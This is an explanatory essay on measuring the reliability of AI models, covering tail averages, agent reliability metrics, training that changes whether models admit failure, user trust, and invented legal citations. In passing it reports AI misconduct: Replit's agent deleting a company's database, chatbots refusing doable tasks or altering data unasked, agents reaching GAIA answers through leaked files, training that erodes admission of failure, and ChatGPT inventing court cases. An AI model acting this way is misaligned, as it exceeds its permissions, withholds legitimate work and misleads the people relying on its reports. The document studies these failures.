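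Tail averages, the means of the lowest-scoring answers, run into the same shortage of data. The worst 5% of 200 answers is ten answers. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, give a formula for the resulting error. For scores where higher is better, first lower every score above the 5% quantile to that quantile, and call the standard deviation of the new scores s. Then

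standard error of the tail average = s / (0.05 × √n)

Suppose 195 answers score 0.8 and five score 0.2. The mean is 0.785, with a 95% interval of 0.77 to 0.80. The worst ten answers average 0.50, but the interval for their average is 0.24 to 0.76, which is 20 times as wide. Another 200 questions might easily produce three bad answers or eight, and the worst ten would then average 0.62 or 0.32. Estimating the average of the worst answers as precisely as the mean would take 400 times as many questions.

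*SHARP*, the study of social harm mentioned earlier, had more data. It tested 11 models on 901 prompts. AI judges rated each answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and factual unreliability, and the researchers combined the ratings into a risk score with no upper limit. The worst 5% was about 45 prompts per model. For Llama 3.1 405B, the model with the highest risk, the 95% interval was 2.00 to 2.31 for the mean and 6.89 to 10.17 for the tail average.

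The tail averages separated 44 of the 55 pairs of models, but they ranked the models as the means did, except that Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had nearly equal means, swapped places. The paper's abstract reports more than twofold differences in the tail between models with similar averages, but its results table has no such pair. The paper's main example of a decision that the tail would change involves gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-Chat, but both measures rank these models seventh and eighth, and the interval for the difference between their tail averages includes zero.

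The worst answers were more informative than the averages about the kind of harm. Llama 3.1 405B had a higher average rating for factual unreliability than for bias (0.40 against 0.31), but in its worst 5% of answers, bias contributed 39% of the risk score and factual unreliability 19%. A developer who looked only at the averages might have worked on the wrong problem first.

A study of AI agents shows how much a tail average can depend on a single result. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) had agents download trade records from a simulated service that returned errors and duplicates. They ran each model 50 times and scored the cleaned records from 0 to 1 against the correct set. GPT-5 averaged 0.930 across all runs and 0.720 across its worst ten, while Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.924 and 0.799.

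One run accounts for this gap. GPT-5 scored 0 once, and the other nine of its worst ten runs scored about 0.80, so the average is (0 + 9 × 0.80) / 10 = 0.72. Without the failed run, it would be about 0.80, the same as Claude Haiku 4.5's. By the Wilson formula, one complete failure in 50 runs is compatible with a failure rate of 0.4% to 10.5%, and no failures with a rate of up to 7.1%. The data therefore do not show that GPT-5 fails completely more often than Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5 also scored at least 0.9 in 72% of its runs, compared with 60% for Claude Haiku 4.5, so a user who needs nearly complete records might prefer it.

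Zhang and colleagues have stronger evidence about GPT-4o because they repeated the task it had trouble with. Out of 30 attempts to remove duplicates, 14 succeeded and 16 scored 0. In every attempt, GPT-4o first requested page 0, although the service numbered its pages from 1. In the successful attempts it eventually tried another page number, while in the failed ones it kept sending the same request.

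### Setting a limit on the worst answers

A developer can try to keep the tail within a limit as well as measure it. Chen and colleagues do this without retraining the model. For each prompt, the model writes several candidate answers, and a program scores each one for harmfulness. The system discards candidates that score above a cut-off and replies with one of the rest. If none remain, it declines to answer.

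The difficulty is choosing the cut-off, because machine scores may not match human judgment. The developer therefore collects a sample of prompts and has people rate all the candidate answers. For every possible cut-off, the developer

1. records the worst human rating among the candidates that would remain for each prompt,
2. averages the highest 5% of these ratings over all prompts, and
3. adds a safety margin, which at 95% confidence is 1.64 standard errors.

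The developer then picks the most permissive cut-off for which this total, and the total for every stricter cut-off, stays below the chosen limit. With a large enough sample, there is about a 95% chance that the true tail average is also below the limit.

The guarantee holds even if the model or the machine scores are poor, though poor scores make the system decline more often. It does require that the rated prompts are independent draws from the same population as the prompts the system will get in use, an assumption that a new group of users or a new topic could break. The ratings must also have fixed upper and lower limits.

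A limit on the tail average does not cap the harm from any single answer. Suppose harm ratings run from 0 to 1 and the average for the worst 5% of answers must not exceed 0.25. Out of 10,000 answers, the worst 500 could include 125 rated 1 and still meet the limit if the other 375 were rated 0. Declining to answer also counts as harmless, although NOHARM showed that giving no medical advice can be dangerous.

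The main theorem holds only in the limit of many rated prompts, and it assumes that ratings vary continuously. But harm ratings may be mostly zeros, which brings back the problem of the 50 right answers. If people rate answers to 200 prompts and find nothing harmful, the estimated tail average and its standard error are both zero, so the cut-off satisfies any limit on harm. Yet the model could still give harmful answers to 1.5% of all prompts. If those answers had the maximum rating of 1, the true average of the worst 5% would be 0.3.

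Chen and colleagues also describe more cautious methods that do not use the large-sample approximation but need more data. One requires about 740 rated prompts before it can rule out, at 95% confidence, that all of the worst 5% have the maximum rating.

### When the answer key is wrong

More questions make an estimate more precise, but they cannot correct mistakes in the answer key. Suppose the key is wrong for 2% of a test's questions and a model's real failure rate is 0.1%. The model will appear to fail about 2.1% of the time, and around 95% of those apparent failures will be mistakes in the key. A model ten times as reliable would appear to fail 2.01% of the time. Mistakes in the key distort tail averages even more, because the affected questions would make up two fifths of the worst 5%.

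In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) measured the problem in fifteen older tests that people considered nearly solved. They gave the questions to a range of leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed ambiguous or contradictory questions. In one question, a farmer with ten cattle stalls puts new cows into "each of the twenty stalls". Another question was how many bags of cookies there were. The text had already given the number as 14, but the answer key listed 2.

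| Test | Average errors per model, original | Average errors per model, cleaned | Errors caused by the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% |

On most of the tests, faulty questions and answer keys caused more than half of the apparent errors. But almost every model still made real mistakes on almost every cleaned test apart from the simplest arithmetic. The models dated from January 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

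Vendrow and colleagues count a model as passing a cleaned test if it gets every question right. Many models passed the simplest test, which has 150 questions. By the 3/n rule, a perfect score on 150 questions still allows a failure rate as high as about 2%, so passing is weaker evidence of reliability than it sounds.

The cleaning may also have missed some mistakes, because nobody inspected questions on which every model agreed with the answer key. Human checkers can also introduce errors. Vendrow and colleagues compared 100 of their mathematics questions with another team's corrected version and found one disagreement, where an expert on the other team had replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The cleaned tests also leave out ambiguous questions, so they do not measure how models handle the unclear questions that users ask.

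With most of the false alarms gone, the researchers could study the remaining failures individually, and they found that some followed patterns. When a question asked which of two events happened second, three models usually named the first. Vendrow and colleagues generated more questions like this, and each of the three models failed on over 85% of them. An early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up the result of a division that was already a whole number, answering 738 buses instead of 737. It did this on 20% of similar problems whose answer was a prime number. Once researchers know of a pattern like this, they can measure it with relatively few questions, since 400 are enough to estimate a 20% failure rate with a standard error of two percentage points.

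## Whether failures can be foreseen

An error does less damage if someone expects it and checks the answer before acting. A user might foresee a failure from the question if the system does badly on certain subjects or on hard questions. The system might also flag its answer as uncertain.

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) examined whether a question's difficulty helps predict when a model will fail. It compared earlier and later models from three families (GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM). The models did better on questions that people found easy, but even the largest were not reliable at any level of difficulty. Later models also declined fewer questions and gave plausible wrong answers more often.

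Those models are long out of date, and newer models don't inevitably decline to answer less often. As described earlier, GPT-6 Astra abstained far more readily than its predecessor with no loss of accuracy. The finding about easy questions has held up better. In early 2025, almost every leading model still made mistakes on simple tests after Vendrow and colleagues had removed the faulty questions.

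### Four dimensions of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure how foreseeable failures are in agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as a web browser. The Princeton researchers borrow from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries to divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They measure these with twelve metrics, each running from 0 to 1.

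The researchers used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and they kept only 26 of its 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. Each agent attempted every task five times.

Consistency is partly about whether an agent gets the same result each time. If it succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, then

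outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent scores 1 for consistency if it succeeds on all five attempts or fails on all five. Four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. According to the project's online dashboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the preprint's formula mistakenly gave 0 to every task with mixed results, and four readers reported the error. The consistency score also covers whether the agent takes similar steps and uses similar amounts of time and money on each attempt.

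Robustness is accuracy under altered conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. The researchers made tools fail at random, changed data formats and reworded the instructions. An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 72% when the instructions are reworded scores 0.9.

For predictability, the agent rates its confidence in its work after each task. If c is that confidence, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, then

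predictability = 1 − average of (c − y)²

This is a version of the Brier score, long used to grade forecasts. An agent that is 90% confident scores 0.99 on a task it gets right and 0.19 on one it gets wrong.

Rabanser and colleagues also report calibration and discrimination separately. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. An agent that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated. But its discrimination is 0.5, the same as chance, so its ratings don't help a user decide which answers to check.

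Safety depends on how often an agent breaks rules, such as refunding the wrong amount, and how serious the violations are:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

An AI judge finds the violations, and their severity counts as 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out so that good scores on the other three cannot obscure a rare disaster.

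### Reliability as accuracy rose

The preprint tested 14 models released over 18 months. Accuracy rose steadily, but reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Kahn (2026), in *AI agents are getting more capable, but reliability is lagging*, reported that reliability rose one-seventh as fast as accuracy on the customer service benchmark and half as fast on the other. Kahn probably swapped the two figures, because the preprint found the weaker gains on GAIA.

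The current dashboard covers 15 agents, the newest from the first half of 2026. It averages the two benchmarks.

| Agent | Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Overall reliability | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most reliable overall | 74.6% | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Most accurate | 80.0% | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.1% | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
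| Least accurate | 16.7% | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

Accuracy and overall reliability have a correlation of 0.92 across all 15 agents, and ten extra points of accuracy go with about 0.03 more reliability. The slope looks shallow partly because the reliability scale is compressed. An agent that fails five tasks in six still scores 0.69 on reliability, which leaves little room to improve.

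Reliability still lags accuracy when each is measured by how far it falls short of a perfect score, but by much less. Between the least accurate agent and the most reliable one, the share of failed tasks drops by 70% (from 83.3% to 25.4%), and the shortfall in reliability drops by 58% (from 0.31 to 0.13).

The link with accuracy comes mainly from predictability, which has a correlation of 0.93 with accuracy, compared with 0.54 for consistency and 0.31 for robustness. Rabanser and colleagues designed their metrics to be independent of accuracy, but the Brier score, which they use to measure predictability, depends on it. An agent that always reports 100% confidence gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy.

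A fairer baseline is an agent that always states its own average accuracy as its confidence. With an accuracy of p, it would score 1 − p(1 − p), which is 0.84 at 80% accuracy. Only three of the 15 agents beat this uninformative baseline, and the most accurate agent, at 0.81, does not.

Its discrimination of 0.54 is also barely above chance. The 15 agents scored between 0.54 and 0.75. On GAIA, newer models were better calibrated but mostly worse at distinguishing their successes from their failures. On τ-bench, most models' confidence ratings were no better than random for choosing which results to trust, although Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did somewhat better.

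### What a warning is worth

Rabanser and colleagues argue that a system that fails in expected ways is often preferable to one that fails rarely but unpredictably. This depends on how much harm the missed errors do and how much work it takes to check flagged answers. Suppose system A makes 5 errors in 100 answers and flags none of them. System B makes 10 errors but flags 15 answers as doubtful, including 9 of the errors. If the user checks every flagged answer and corrects the errors, 1 error remains with system B, compared with 5 with system A, but the user has to check 15 answers.

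If an undetected error costs E and a check costs C, the total costs are

system A: 5E

system B: 1E + 15C

B takes less time than A when 4E is more than 15C, so an undetected error must waste more than 3.75 times as much time as a check takes. If a check takes five minutes and an undetected error wastes an hour, the total is 300 minutes for A and 135 for B. If the error wastes only ten minutes, the total is 50 minutes for A and 85 for B.

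An error can cost far more than checking the answer. Rabanser and colleagues describe a chatbot that wrongly told an Air Canada customer he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. A tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages. An employee could probably have looked up the policy in minutes.

The quality of the flags matters as much as the price of checking.

| Answers B flags | Errors among them | Errors B misses | B is better if an undetected error costs more than |
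|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 9 | 1 | 3.75 checks |
| 15 | 7 | 3 | 7.5 checks |
| 15 | 6 | 4 | 15 checks |
| 15 | 5 or fewer | 5 or more | never better |
| 40 | 9 | 1 | 10 checks |

If B flagged 15 answers at random, only one or two of them would be wrong, and A would be better no matter what checking cost. Checkers also make mistakes. If they correct only 80% of the errors in the flagged answers, the threshold in the original example rises from 3.75 to about 6.8.

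The example assumes better flags than any agent on the dashboard could provide. B's flags catch nine of ten errors and wrongly mark 6 of the 90 correct answers, which gives a discrimination of 0.92. The best agent scored 0.75. A yes-or-no flag with that score would catch six of the ten errors if it marked 15 answers, so B would be worthwhile only if an undetected error were worse than having to do 15 checks. At a discrimination of 0.65, B would miss more errors than A makes.

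If an undetected error costs more than 85 times as much as a check, checking all 100 answers costs less than relying on B's flags, and A and B then cost the same. B therefore has an advantage only when an undetected error costs between 3.75 and 85 times as much as a check.

B's advantage also disappears if A is accurate enough. If A made only one error in 100 answers, that error would do no more damage than the one B misses, and nobody would have to check any answers. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, a post about the study, concede that high accuracy could make reliability unimportant, but they put the threshold for high-stakes autonomous work at 99.9% to 99.999%. That may be right for an agent that must work alone, but a much smaller lead in accuracy can be enough for someone choosing between two systems.

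This is consistent with the earlier argument for choosing the system with the lowest average harm. Flags are useful because they lower the average harm, but the effort spent on checks should be counted in the same total. In penalty scoring, a flag is an abstention whose penalty is the effort of one check.

Failures can also be foreseen without flags if they always occur on the same tasks. A company could then give those tasks to people and the rest to the agent. But it must first find out which tasks those are. A new user has no warning of a failure even if it happens the same way every time, as with ChatGPT Health's missing crisis banner.

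### The choices behind the score

The outcome-consistency formula gives a high score to an agent that fails every time. The least accurate agent on the dashboard scored 0.80 on this metric, compared with 0.71 for GPT-5.5, which completed more than four times as many tasks. Rabanser and colleagues designed it this way to measure repeatability separately from success, so a consistency score is of little use without the agent's accuracy.

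Five attempts per task are also too few to measure consistency well. An agent with an even chance of success should score 0, but it will average 0.2 because its five results often lean one way by luck.

A review on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, strongly recommended acceptance but raised several other problems:

- The equal weights are only a default, and the paper gives little guidance on choosing others.
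- Both benchmarks are general-purpose, while fields such as medicine and law have their own kinds of failure.
- The confidence ratings come from the agents themselves and may change with the wording of the request.
- An AI judge of unknown reliability decides how severe the violations are.

The reviewer also asked whether the metrics overlap.

Rankings on the dashboard depend on how the three dimensions are weighted. A different agent leads on each dimension, and the leader on robustness ranks seventh overall. On consistency alone, an agent with 27.6% accuracy would rank above GPT-5.5 (0.76 versus 0.72). The overall score uses only eight of the twelve metrics. It omits discrimination, the most direct measure of whether users could tell which results to doubt, so the most accurate agent ranks third despite its near-random confidence ratings.

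Rabanser and colleagues address several of these points. They accept that their choice of metrics is partly subjective, that the two benchmarks are a narrow sample and that AI judging introduces errors of its own. They advise users to choose weights that suit their needs, since a brainstorming tool, for example, should not produce the same ideas every time. They defend self-reported confidence as the only kind available to people who use leading models through standard interfaces. They also chose the metrics before running the experiments, so they could not have picked the ones that made progress look slow.

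The small number of tasks on τ-bench remains a serious weakness. With 26 tasks and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error can be as large as eight percentage points, so many differences between agents could be due to the choice of tasks. While preparing the final version, the researchers also found that agents could reach the correct answers to GAIA, either in a file left in their working directory or on websites that host the test. They closed these routes and reported that the general trend still held.

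Rabanser and colleagues also argue that their metrics could have given early warning of real incidents, such as when Replit's coding agent deleted a company's database in July 2025. But they matched each incident to the relevant metrics afterwards and did not test the products involved, so their argument is not evidence that the metrics predict such failures.

### Training that changes whether models admit failure

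System B is useful only if its warnings remain dependable when the developer trains a new version. A September 2026 study suggests they may not. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to solve arithmetic puzzles in which it had to combine four numbers to reach a target.

The model could already report its failures. The researchers then trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct solutions but not for admitting that an attempt had failed. They repeated the procedure 20 times with different random seeds.

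The resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles and admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. If two of these models each solved 40 puzzles out of 100, their accuracy would be the same, but the one with the highest admission rate would leave about 6 of its 60 failures unadmitted and the one with the lowest would leave about 45.

Very small changes produced this spread. In one experiment, Feng and colleagues changed only how the computer split up its calculations, which slightly alters the rounding, and admission rates ranged from 19% to 85%. In another, they resumed training ten times from the same model, saved halfway through, and changed only the random choices made after that. The final rates ranged from 11% to 88%, though the other seven tests of this kind varied much less.

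The researchers' explanation is that a behaviour can drift during training if the reward does not depend on it. They tested this with a polite phrase, "Thanks for the question." When nothing in the prompt determined whether the model should use the phrase, its frequency ranged from 0 to 90% across training runs. When a marker in the prompt showed whether to use it, 19 of 20 models followed the rule perfectly at the end of training.

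When Feng and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the starting model's behaviour on failed attempts, admission rates became much more consistent. With the penalty, the small model solved fewer puzzles, but a larger one with 7 billion parameters solved slightly more.

The evidence comes from narrow tasks and from models much smaller than the leading ones. In a test of models with 32 billion parameters, admission rates again varied widely, but so did the share of puzzles solved (30% to 62%), so the test does not show that honesty about failure can change while accuracy stays stable. The admission rate also covers only failed attempts, so it does not measure how often a model wrongly doubts a correct answer, which would add to the work of checking.

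Even so, developers have reason to retest a model's warnings after each round of training, because an unchanged accuracy score doesn't show that the warnings still work.

### Accurate on one run, nothing on the next

Some failures are hard to foresee but easy to notice. In *Beyond accuracy*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 chatbots a clerical task from medical education. Each had to read a 60-question endocrinology exam and fill in a table with eight details about every question, such as its type, score and difficulty. The chatbots did not answer the exam questions. The researchers ran the task three times on the ordinary web version of each chatbot in May and June 2026.

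An item counted as correct only if all eight details were right. Failed runs scored zero.

| Chatbot | Correct items in completed runs | Correct items over all three runs | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | Nothing |
| GLM-5.1 | 100% | 66.7% | Refused to read the file once |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 66.7% | Cut off by the platform once |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 33.3% | Said it could not do the task twice |
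| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 25.6% | 25.6% | Shortened or rewrote entries |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reliability, not accuracy, determines whether a chatbot is fit for this work. They say that a single test would have placed GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash among the best, but it could also have produced a failed run, which was the more likely result for Gemini.

They also describe the results as sharply divided, with five chatbots at 90% or above and seven below 70%. This gap is partly a result of using only three runs, because a chatbot that is perfect whenever it finishes can score only 0%, 33.3%, 66.7% or 100%. One failed run in three is compatible with a failure rate from 6% to 79% by the Wilson formula, and no failed runs with a rate of up to 56%. The results show that complete failures happen, but they can't be used to rank the chatbots by how often they fail completely.

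Scoring a failed run as zero also gives an obvious failure the same score as a table full of wrong entries. A user who gets no table knows at once that something is wrong and can try again. If a chatbot fails visibly on a third of its runs, independently each time, it needs an average of 1.5 attempts to finish. Retrying is a nuisance for a person, but a failed run could stop an automated process that cannot retry.

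ChatGPT's failures were harder to manage. It returned all 60 items every time, but about three quarters of them had at least one detail wrong, so someone would have had to check every row. Four of the chatbots also replaced the examiner's classification of one question with their own, without being asked. The altered entry looked like any other, so someone would have had to compare the table with the original exam to find it.

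## How people come to trust a system that is usually right

When a system gives no useful warning of its errors, users have to judge it by the answers they have already seen. Those answers reveal little about rare failures. If a system fails on 2% of questions, independently each time, the chance of seeing no failure in 20 answers is

0.98²⁰ = 0.67

The table shows what 1,000 users of this system would find after 20 answers each.

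| Failures in 20 answers | Users out of 1,000 | Failure rate the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| None | 668 | 0% |
| One | 272 | 5% |
| Two or more | 60 | 10% or more |

No user sees the true error rate of 2%. If users judged the system only by their own experience, about two thirds would trust it too much and one third too little.

A run of answers without a failure is evidence that a system isn't bad, because one that fails on 10% of questions would get through 20 without a failure only 12% of the time. The same run is much less useful for distinguishing a good system from a very good one. If someone starts out thinking that failure rates of 2% and 0.2% are equally likely, 20 good answers raise the probability of the lower rate only from 50% to 59%. By the 3/n rule, a system with a 2% failure rate would have to answer about 150 questions to have a 95% chance of failing at least once.

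These figures assume that users notice every wrong answer. If they notice only one in four, about 90% of them will think that all 20 answers were right. Someone who checks the first 20 answers, finds nothing wrong and stops checking will accept about 20 wrong answers in the next 1,000.

### From one question to another

People also use a system's answers to some questions to guess how it will do on others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 such guesses. Survey participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered another question and could revise their estimate.

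For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one did not change people's estimates of whether it would get the other right. Vafa and colleagues therefore focused on pairs where a change was likely to matter, and trained a small language model to predict when people would revise their estimates. This small model predicted a revision 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. In one example, people who saw a model fail an easy question about colour doubted it on a hard chemistry question, while seeing it get the easy question right changed their estimates little.

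When someone answers a question correctly, we expect them to answer similar questions correctly too. This reasoning works for people, whose abilities tend to go together, but it often misleads users of language models. Llama-2 70B correctly worked out a soccer player's position after a series of swaps, then failed on an almost identical question. People who saw the first answer became more confident that the model would get the second question right.

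A more capable model can therefore have a higher error rate in use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who has seen the second model solve a hard calculus problem might give it 100 questions of each of the three types, and would get 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. The same user would give the first model only the 100 arithmetic questions, and it would answer them all correctly. The second model is still the better choice if a right answer does more good than a wrong one does harm.

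Vafa and colleagues compared people's predicted beliefs with the results of eight models. GPT-4 matched expectations best when right and wrong answers counted equally, but worst for a very cautious user, who relies on a model only when at least 99% sure it will be right. The researchers conclude that larger models can create false confidence, but the scores for the cautious user ranged only from 0.379 for GPT-4 to 0.392 for the best model. At that level of caution, the score roughly equals the average chance people give a model of being wrong on the questions it gets wrong. People would therefore give any of the eight models a roughly 60% chance of correctly answering questions it was going to fail, and the evidence for this shared overestimate is stronger than the evidence that GPT-4 ranks last.

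### How an answer is worded

The answer itself might contain clues that it is wrong. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people notice these clues. Each of 301 participants read answers to 40 questions, with the model's explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. The researchers also calculated each model's internal confidence from the probabilities it gave to possible answers, which users normally do not see.

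The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with a discrimination of 0.75 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. People who read the standard explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. Discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with replies of about nine words that gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure".

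People responded to such phrases. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings of answers whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became more accurate. Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, probably because they lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

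The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models in this study were right only 50% to 63% of the time, too low to count as "usually right". Some of the participants' overconfidence may come from expecting a more typical mix of questions.

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of wording alone by showing 25 people trivia questions and only the opening words of an AI assistant's reply. People chose to rely on the assistant nearly 90% of the time when it began with a phrase like "I'm certain it's", and about as often when it began with "The answer is". When it began with a hedge, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. People therefore treated an answer without a hedge as a confident one, and the models of 2023 rarely hedged unless prompted to.

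Training may have contributed to this. Zhou and colleagues tested a reward model, a program that scores answers during training, on different opening phrases. It gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and hedged ones −1.86.

### After people see an error

Dietvorst and colleagues reported in 2015 that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms a human, a tendency that became known as algorithm aversion. Other researchers have since found that people trust algorithms too much in some settings. Newer experiments suggest that trust depends largely on whether people find out about the errors.

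Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments for *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In the first, 123 students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, and got about half of them right. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an assistant built on GPT-4.5, which the researchers told to argue for a particular answer. Depending on the student, it argued for the right answer always, half the time or never in the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer. The students learned the correct answer after every conversation.

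| Assistant's record in the first four conversations | Students who adopted its answer in the fifth |
|---|---|
| Always right | 95% |
| Right half the time | 80% |
| Always wrong | 61% |

About 40% would have switched by chance, because they felt unsure about the fifth question. The assistant's record made a difference, but most students still followed an assistant that had just been wrong four times in a row.

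After being right four times, an assistant argued for a false answer to 24 students and persuaded 96% of them. Its good record was only part of the reason, because students tended to trust the assistant from the start. In first conversations, it talked students out of a correct answer 61% of the time, even though these were questions they felt sure about. Across all 123 students in the study, average confidence on the fifth question rose from 21% to 76%, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

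Without feedback, students did not learn which assistants to trust. According to the paper's summary figures, people who got feedback adopted a previously helpful assistant's answer 67% of the time and an unhelpful assistant's answer 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues treat the two assistants as equally persuasive. In another experiment, people followed AI advisers more often than human ones (83% against 65%), and a good record helped the AI advisers more than the human ones.

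Ordinary chatbots are not designed to persuade people of false answers, and few are wrong four times in a row, so these percentages do not apply to everyday use. But someone using a system with a 2% failure rate has even fewer errors to learn from, and usually has nobody to tell them the right answer.

Zhou and colleagues also tested people who did get feedback, using a 50-round game about capital cities. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and got nothing for looking the answer up. Each version of the game had 25 players, though the researchers left out the lowest-scoring fifth.

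| Assistant's wording in the first 20 rounds | Good decisions in those rounds | Good decisions in the last 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Five wrong answers sounded sure | 76% | 86% |
| Five right answers sounded unsure | 66% | 98% |

In the last 30 rounds, the assistant sounded confident only when it was right. Players who had met the five confident errors still did worse than the others. Hedged answers were always wrong in this version, and these players relied on them about 9% of the time. If the last 30 rounds contained equal numbers of confident and hedged answers, that explains about a third of the players' late mistakes, and the rest came from looking up confident answers that were right. The lasting effect was therefore mostly too little trust, which fits the finding by Dietvorst and colleagues.

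People are most likely to trust a system too much when its errors are rare or hard to recognise, its answers sound confident and nobody tells them the correct answer. They are more likely to trust it too little when they find out about an error at once, especially if the question seemed easy or the error came early. This can leave them worse off. Someone who sees one failure and switches from a system that is wrong 2% of the time to a source that is wrong 5% of the time will get, on average, three more wrong answers in every 100.

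People report widely different reactions to errors. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a survey with open-ended answers, 31% of participants reported a significant loss of trust after getting false answers, while others reported no change. More commonly, participants said they kept a general confidence in the models but stayed critical. Only two said they used them less. But what people say about their trust may not match what they do. The students in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues rated the always-wrong assistant 5.6 out of 7 for how often it was incorrect, yet 61% took its advice on the last question.

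### Invented court cases

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers in New York filed a brief that cited at least six court decisions invented by ChatGPT. When the court and the other side questioned the citations, the lawyers at first stood by them and submitted copies of the supposed opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods.

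An invented citation can look just like a real one, with party names, a court and a year. One expert explains in AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that no lawyer knows every past case, so the only way to tell is to look the citation up. Time pressure adds to the problem, and a judge interviewed for the same article said that too many lawyers still do not understand the technology's limits.

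Having several lawyers on a case does not guarantee that any of them will check the citations. A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over one brief that cited invented authorities, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The judge fined two of them. The third said he had received the brief at the last minute, but took responsibility.

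In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, ruled on a similar failure in *Fletcher v. Experian*. It fined a lawyer $2,500 after finding that she had used AI to write much or all of a reply brief without verifying the quotations and citations. Gould recounts in *Fifth Circuit Explains How (Not) to Use AI in Briefing* that she had also given the court evasive explanations. The court wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating".

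People do not always check more carefully after being caught. In June 2026, Masnick reported on the website Techdirt that lawyers for an American campaign group had cited invented cases in a brief, then filed a corrected version that contained more of them. None of these accounts shows that a run of good answers had made the lawyers careless. They may have been rushed, or may not have known that chatbots invent cases.

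Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that Charlotin's database reached 2,334 cases in late November 2026. The quarterly number fell from 462 to 435 to 376 over the first three quarters, and the fourth-quarter count was 117 at the time of the report. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools.

Some of the decline may disappear as more decisions are added to the database. The quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. But the database had about 712 at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). If the quarters go by the date of the decision, Charlotin has since added more than 200 older cases, and could also add more to the latest quarters.

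These counts cannot be turned into an error rate because the database does not contain the total number of filings that people prepared with AI. If there were a million, 2,334 bad ones would be 0.23%, and if there were 20 million, they would be 0.01%. The database also leaves out invented citations that no court noticed and those that a lawyer caught before filing, and one decision can cover many invented citations. The count could rise because more people use AI or because judges check more carefully, even if the models have improved.

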